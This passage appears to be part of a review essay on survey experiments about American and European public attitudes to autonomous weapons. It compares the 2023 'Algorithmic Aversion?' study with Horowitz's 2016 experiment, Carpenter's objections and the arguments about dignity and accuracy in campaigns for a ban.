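- Only humans should be allowed to kill other humans.
- A new method of execution would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously.

The third statement followed a story in which the government was considering an "autonomous execution module" for prisons. The researchers chose this scenario as a parallel to autonomous weapons because in both cases a machine decides about a human life. Each person's score was the average of their three answers.

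People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This held when the researchers controlled for demographics, politics, attitudes to robots and approval of drone strikes, but not when they weighted the sample to resemble the US population. In the two groups told that the autonomous drone made fewer errors, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The researchers take this to mean that many people will set dignity aside when the machine is more accurate, and their data are consistent with that. But each group had only about 170 people, so the analysis could easily have missed a weaker relationship.

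The result is a correlation, because nobody assigned people their level of concern. Caring about dignity may have led people to choose the pilot, or they may have chosen the pilot for some other reason and a month later given answers that fitted their choice.

Some of the correlation may be built into the measure, because agreeing that only humans should kill humans is close to preferring the human pilot. The statement about terrorists has nothing to do with machines, so someone who strongly agrees with it may dislike both drones equally. The execution story is about machines, but it concerns a prisoner, and people may feel differently about the death penalty than about air strikes. Averaging the answers hides which of these attitudes is related to the choice. The researchers accept that the measure may not capture every aspect of the argument and suggest using more scenarios in later studies.

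### When people object to the machine but not in the name of dignity

Most Americans don't seem to think that an autonomous drone is worse for human dignity than one flown by a human pilot. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference. Yet 41% said it was less ethical for the computer program to kill someone than for the human pilot to do it. People who thought so were more likely to prefer the pilot, while beliefs about dignity were unrelated to which drone people preferred.

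The wording may explain part of this. In the main experiment, nobody in the control group used the word "dignity" or wrote about treating people as objects. But one person wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and another that "Humans have compassion, computers don't." Philosophers who defend the dignity argument say something similar. A respondent who hears "dignity" may think of how gruesome a death is, and death by missile is equally gruesome whether a human or a machine aims it. The 71% figure is good evidence that "dignity" is the wrong word for the objection, but weaker evidence that people reject the idea behind it.

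The Dutch study by Verdiesen and colleagues found mixed results on the same question. The ministry's staff thought the human-operated drone showed more respect for human dignity, rating it 36 out of 100 on average, compared with under 30 for both autonomous versions. The online civilians rated all three at about 30. Both groups gave even the human-operated drone a low score, which is not surprising given that the strike had killed five children.

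Jungherr and colleagues avoided the word "dignity" and asked about principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions. In the nine countries they studied, people with this view were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force, but not of military AI in general. This is also a correlation, and the question is again close to the attitude it is meant to explain. The result does suggest that these people object to a machine deciding to kill rather than to every military use of AI.

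*Algorithmic Aversion?* also compared the concerns with each other. In an exploratory analysis, people's choice was predicted by their beliefs about expected errors, military effectiveness and the ethics of the killing, but not by their beliefs about legal accountability, moral responsibility, dignity, cost, or the restraint leaders would feel about using force in future.

This analysis included about 160 people. If 7% of them chose the autonomous drone, as in the main experiment's control group, that would be about 11 people, far too few to reliably tell apart the roles of eight overlapping beliefs. The beliefs that did not predict the choice may therefore still matter, and the results for the three that did could change in a larger sample.

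Other research also casts doubt on whether expected errors fully explain people's reluctance. Zwald and colleagues found that autonomy had little effect on how far Americans trusted a system's reliability, although it did reduce their "interpersonal trust", the kind we place in other people. The finding on reliability is hard to reconcile with the much higher risk of misidentification that respondents on Prolific expected from the autonomous drone. People may trust a machine to work properly in general and still doubt that it can tell a civilian from an insurgent. But if they also have less interpersonal trust in it, some of their reluctance is probably not about accuracy.

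## Comparison with Horowitz, and what the findings mean for a ban

*Algorithmic Aversion?* builds on the experiment that Carpenter criticised, which Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania published in *Research & Politics* in 2016. Horowitz had presented people with a military advantage of using killer robots. In the 2023 experiment, the benefit was fewer mistakes about civilians, which is harder for supporters of a ban to dismiss as self-interest.

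### What Horowitz found

Horowitz asked some Americans a version of the question from Carpenter's 2013 survey, without any context. According to Carpenter's essay on Duck of Minerva, 48% of this group opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Others first read that the weapons would protect US troops, or read about how effective they were. Horowitz explained in a reply on the same blog that he told some people the weapons were more effective than the alternatives and told others they were not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

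Accounts differ on how far opposition fell. Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, put opposition at 27% when the weapons protected US soldiers and outperformed remote-operated ones. Carpenter wrote that 50% remained "strongly opposed" even after favourable framing. Her figure is hard to reconcile with the baseline, because it would mean that more people were strongly opposed with favourable framing than were opposed at all without it. She may have taken it from a different measure. The 27% fits better with Horowitz's own statement that support rose significantly, but it is also second-hand.

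Horowitz used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), but argued that his results are credible because his baseline partly matched Carpenter's representative survey. The match is closer for opposition (48% against Carpenter's 55%) than for support (38% against 26%), so his respondents may have been easier to win over than Americans in general.

| | 2016 experiment | 2023 experiment |
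|---|---|---|
| What varied | Protection of US troops and military effectiveness | Risk to civilians, and whether officers would answer for unlawful deaths |
| What people answered | Whether they supported or opposed autonomous weapons | Which of two drones a commander should use |
| Sample | US convenience sample | 999 US adults on Prolific, with quotas for gender and party |
| Baseline | 48% opposed, 38% in favour, 15% unsure | 7% chose the autonomous drone |

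Horowitz's 48% baseline and the 93% baseline in the 2023 experiment come from different questions, so they don't show that opposition rose. Someone who supports the army owning autonomous weapons may still want a human pilot for a strike on a village. Horowitz would count that person as a supporter, but the 2023 experiment would count them among the 93% who rejected the autonomous weapon. Press, Sagan and Valentino also got different results from different questions in an experiment on nuclear weapons. In one scenario, 39% of people preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one, but 52% were willing to approve the nuclear strike.

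The changes in support aren't comparable either. Going by Galliott and Wyatt's figure, opposition fell by 21 percentage points in Horowitz's experiment, while an advantage in accuracy raised the autonomous drone's share by 48 points in the later one. But a slight change of preference can reverse someone's choice between two drones, whereas an opponent of autonomous weapons may need a much stronger reason to stop opposing them. The larger change therefore doesn't show that Americans care more about foreign civilians than about their own troops.

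Both drones in the 2023 scenario kept soldiers out of danger, so protecting troops was also no reason to prefer one over the other. That may be one reason why so few people chose the autonomous drone, since Carpenter had found that supporters of autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect US troops.

The three researchers confirmed Horowitz's general finding that Americans are reluctant at first to support autonomous weapons, but less so when the weapon has an advantage. They also found that the advantage can be humanitarian, and that it can lead a majority to prefer the autonomous weapon even when a human-operated one is available. In their four-country study, Rosendorf and colleagues found that people outside the United States responded similarly to information about risk.

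### Carpenter's objections to this kind of experiment

Carpenter objected that Horowitz's study had asked leading questions, offered only favourable hypotheticals, and measured self-interest instead of conscience. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if she had primed people with stories of weapons attacking their own users.

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know whether the arguments people are likely to hear would change their minds. In his view, people who know little about the subject answer a question without context by instinct, and some of their answers may be "non-attitudes", a term he takes from the political scientist John Zaller for opinions that hardly exist until someone asks. He added that Carpenter's question is framed too, because it mixes up what people think of autonomy with what they think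 of weapons.

In the comments, Carpenter clarified that she objected to Horowitz's conclusion, not to survey experiments as such. He had concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the Martens Clause because of public opposition. She has a point, because favorable information would probably raise support for almost any weapon, so the amount of opposition that remains is more informative. Carpenter's example is torture, which a majority of Americans still opposed when researchers presented scenarios designed to justify it. Autonomous weapons look rather like torture in this respect if half of Horowitz's respondents really stayed strongly opposed, but not if only 27% stayed opposed.

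The 2023 experiment is less open to the complaint about leading questions. Respondents compared two weapons, one group read that both were equally accurate, and everyone could explain their choice in their own words, which is what Carpenter recommends. But even the control group was primed, because everyone read just before choosing that civilians might be wrongly identified as targets. This makes it less surprising that most people in the control group who chose the pilot mentioned errors, and that hardly anyone mentioned responsibility. Carpenter's respondents had no such reminder, so their written answers are better evidence of what comes to mind unprompted.

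Carpenter's complaint about favourable hypotheticals still applies in part. She had wanted Horowitz to include the things that worried people in her survey, such as civilian deaths, robots malfunctioning, and a greater likelihood of war. Horowitz answered that he left out a condition in which the weapons were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them. He was testing how firm that opposition was, and he strongly suspected that bad news would increase it. Rosendorf and colleagues did vary the risk to civilians but, like Horowitz, had no group in which the autonomous drone was the less accurate one.

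Support could hardly have fallen below 7%, so a better test would start from the version in which 62% chose the autonomous drone and add bad news, for example that the drone makes fewer mistakes but once destroyed a crowded school. If support then collapsed, we would know that attitudes can shift in both directions, and that supporters of the weapons can't count on keeping a majority either.

The objection about conscience is weakest against the 2023 experiment. Carpenter accused Horowitz of asking people to turn their consciences off long enough to answer his questions, because he had them think about military necessity and ignore harm to civilians. People who choose the drone that endangers fewer civilians are not obviously ignoring their consciences, and Carpenter herself wrote that the belief that autonomous weapons would protect civilians better is a moral argument. In *Building social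 science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of his reply, Horowitz noted that some people might value civilian protection only because it makes a war look legitimate. He added that moral judgements can take consequences into account, unless one reads the Martens Clause as forbidding that. The 2023 result is more awkward for campaigners than Horowitz's was, since it suggests that the public conscience could favour the weapon if the facts were as the researchers described them.

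### From changeable attitudes to a fragile ban

The three researchers infer from the elasticity of attitudes that limits on autonomous weapons "may be unsustainable in the long run". They give the reasoning in only a few sentences, and some of it is implicit. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. People oppose autonomous weapons largely because they expect them to make more errors.
2. The weapons may come to misidentify fewer civilians than human-operated ones.
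3. If they do, people will learn this and believe it.
4. Regulation needs public support to last.
5. Bans on autonomous weapons may therefore prove unsustainable.

The claim about expected errors is too strong, because 86% of people still chose the pilot when both drones were equally accurate. But the argument still holds without it, because many people would accept the machine if it made fewer errors, whatever their original reason for disliking it.

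People who oppose killer robots for moral reasons may be among those who would accept more accurate ones. Horowitz and Maxey tested their theory about moral conviction in two waves of a large American election survey. Such conviction was widespread, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Their 2020 draft had separated "moral instinct" from "moral outcome". Someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill has no reason to change her mind when the machine becomes more accurate, but someone who opposes it because killing civilians is wrong has a very good reason to, and would be acting on his conviction. We therefore can't judge from a poll that finds moral opposition how long that opposition will last.

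Evidence also suggests that people dislike some weapons whatever the results. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, showed 1,046 Americans descriptions of military strikes and randomly varied the weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the effectiveness. Casualties mattered most, but people often supported a strike with a more acceptable weapon even when the alternative was more effective or less deadly. They favoured cyber attacks most, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons.

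Allison and colleagues did not include autonomous weapons in their study. If the public came to see these weapons as it sees chemical weapons, better accuracy might not make them acceptable. Americans don't seem to so far, given how many switched to the autonomous drone for a modest reduction in risk.

Surveys can't determine whether the weapons will become more accurate than people, because that is a technical question. The three researchers say there is no guarantee, but they list reasons for optimism: a machine has no need to protect itself when it is unsure of a target, can combine many sensors, and doesn't panic or take revenge. They also mention that the Patriot, a highly automated missile defence system, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

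In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer were more doubtful, because deciding who counts as a civilian depends on context and requires value judgements. They still thought success "unlikely but not impossible". The weapons will probably become reliable much sooner in places with few civilians to misidentify, such as the high seas. Rosert and Sauer fear that governments would then settle for restricting where the weapons may be used, so a ban might shrink gradually instead of collapsing.

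People would also have to believe the favorable figures on misidentification, and this is the weakest part of the argument, because real figures would be much more controversial than those in the experiment. Carpenter cites the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who found that polls had inflated American support for drone strikes with questions worded as if the strikes were legal and effective. Support fell when the questions didn't assume this, and fell further when they allowed for civilian casualties. A shocking failure might also matter more than years of good statistics, if people are as reluctant to forgive machines as they were in psychological studies of algorithm aversion.

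Allison and colleagues cite research in which politicians changed their views after seeing polls, and in which public resistance made officers wary of recommending force. So public opinion can influence decisions about war, but a treaty doesn't necessarily need majority support in every country. Groups of like-minded states negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN framework, and the United States has joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could survive a shift in American opinion, though American support would matter a great deal if the aim were to get the United States to sign.

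A ban might even help maintain the public opposition it depends on. Allison and colleagues mention experiments in which reminding people of the law may have changed their support for military strikes. No group in the 2023 experiment read that a treaty prohibited the autonomous drone, so we don't know whether 62% would still have chosen it if they had.

The researchers overstate their findings when they write that "the public will support" the weapons if they prove more reliable than human-operated ones. Elsewhere in the article they say only that public demand for the weapons could increase, which is closer to the evidence. Their respondents made a forced choice about a single strike, about a third still chose the pilot when he was much less accurate, and none said whether they would oppose a treaty. The data support the claim that many Americans would probably accept an autonomous weapon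 in a strike like this one if they trusted the figures.

### A principle that people apply loosely

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed people in nine countries about both a concrete weapon and a general principle. Respondents rated how appropriate it was to use an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". They also said how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The results are averages on a scale from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4.

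| Country | Autonomous system that destroys enemy units | AI that identifies targets for air strikes | Machines should never decide about life and death |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.67 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.92 | 6.17 |
| France | 4.42 | 5.03 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.04 | 6.14 |

The autonomous system was the least supported use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. Elsewhere people were lukewarm rather than hostile, even though they had read nothing about the system's accuracy. Germans agreed very strongly with the principle but still rated a weapon that seems to violate it as slightly more appropriate than not.

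This is not necessarily a contradiction. The question described a defence system, which sounds less threatening than a drone hunting for people, and some respondents may have pictured it shooting at tanks or missiles. Many also gave no rating. In France, 674 of 1,000 people rated the autonomous system, while 904 answered the question about the principle. This fits Horowitz's claim that many people have no settled opinion about such weapons.

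Opinion could also shift for reasons unrelated to battlefield accuracy. When Jungherr and colleagues analysed support for the autonomous system alone, the belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor as principled opposition, which predicted lower support. A single survey can't establish that the relationship is causal, but if it is, good experiences with civilian AI could weaken support for a ban before anyone has published reliable figures on misidentification.

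### What campaigners should argue

Rosert and Sauer would make human dignity the basis of the case for banning killer robots. In their view, the argument that the weapons can't distinguish civilians from combatants worked well against landmines and cluster munitions, but it could stop being true of killer robots if the technology improves. It also implies that killing soldiers by algorithm is acceptable as long as no civilian is hurt. They expect dignity to appeal to the public because people's reaction to the weapons is mostly visceral.

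The three researchers agree that better technology could weaken arguments about errors, but they would keep these arguments because they may work well in the short run. They recommend balancing safety arguments with moral ones, because part of the public's aversion seems to come from concerns that no improvement in accuracy would remove.

Their data support this advice better than a campaign centred on the word "dignity", which few respondents connected with their objection. A plainer moral message, that a human should make the decision, seems closer to what people had in mind. But the researchers did not test any campaign messages. Combining the two arguments is also risky, because if campaigners warn that the weapons will kill more civilians and the weapons then prove more accurate, people may stop listening to the moral argument as well.
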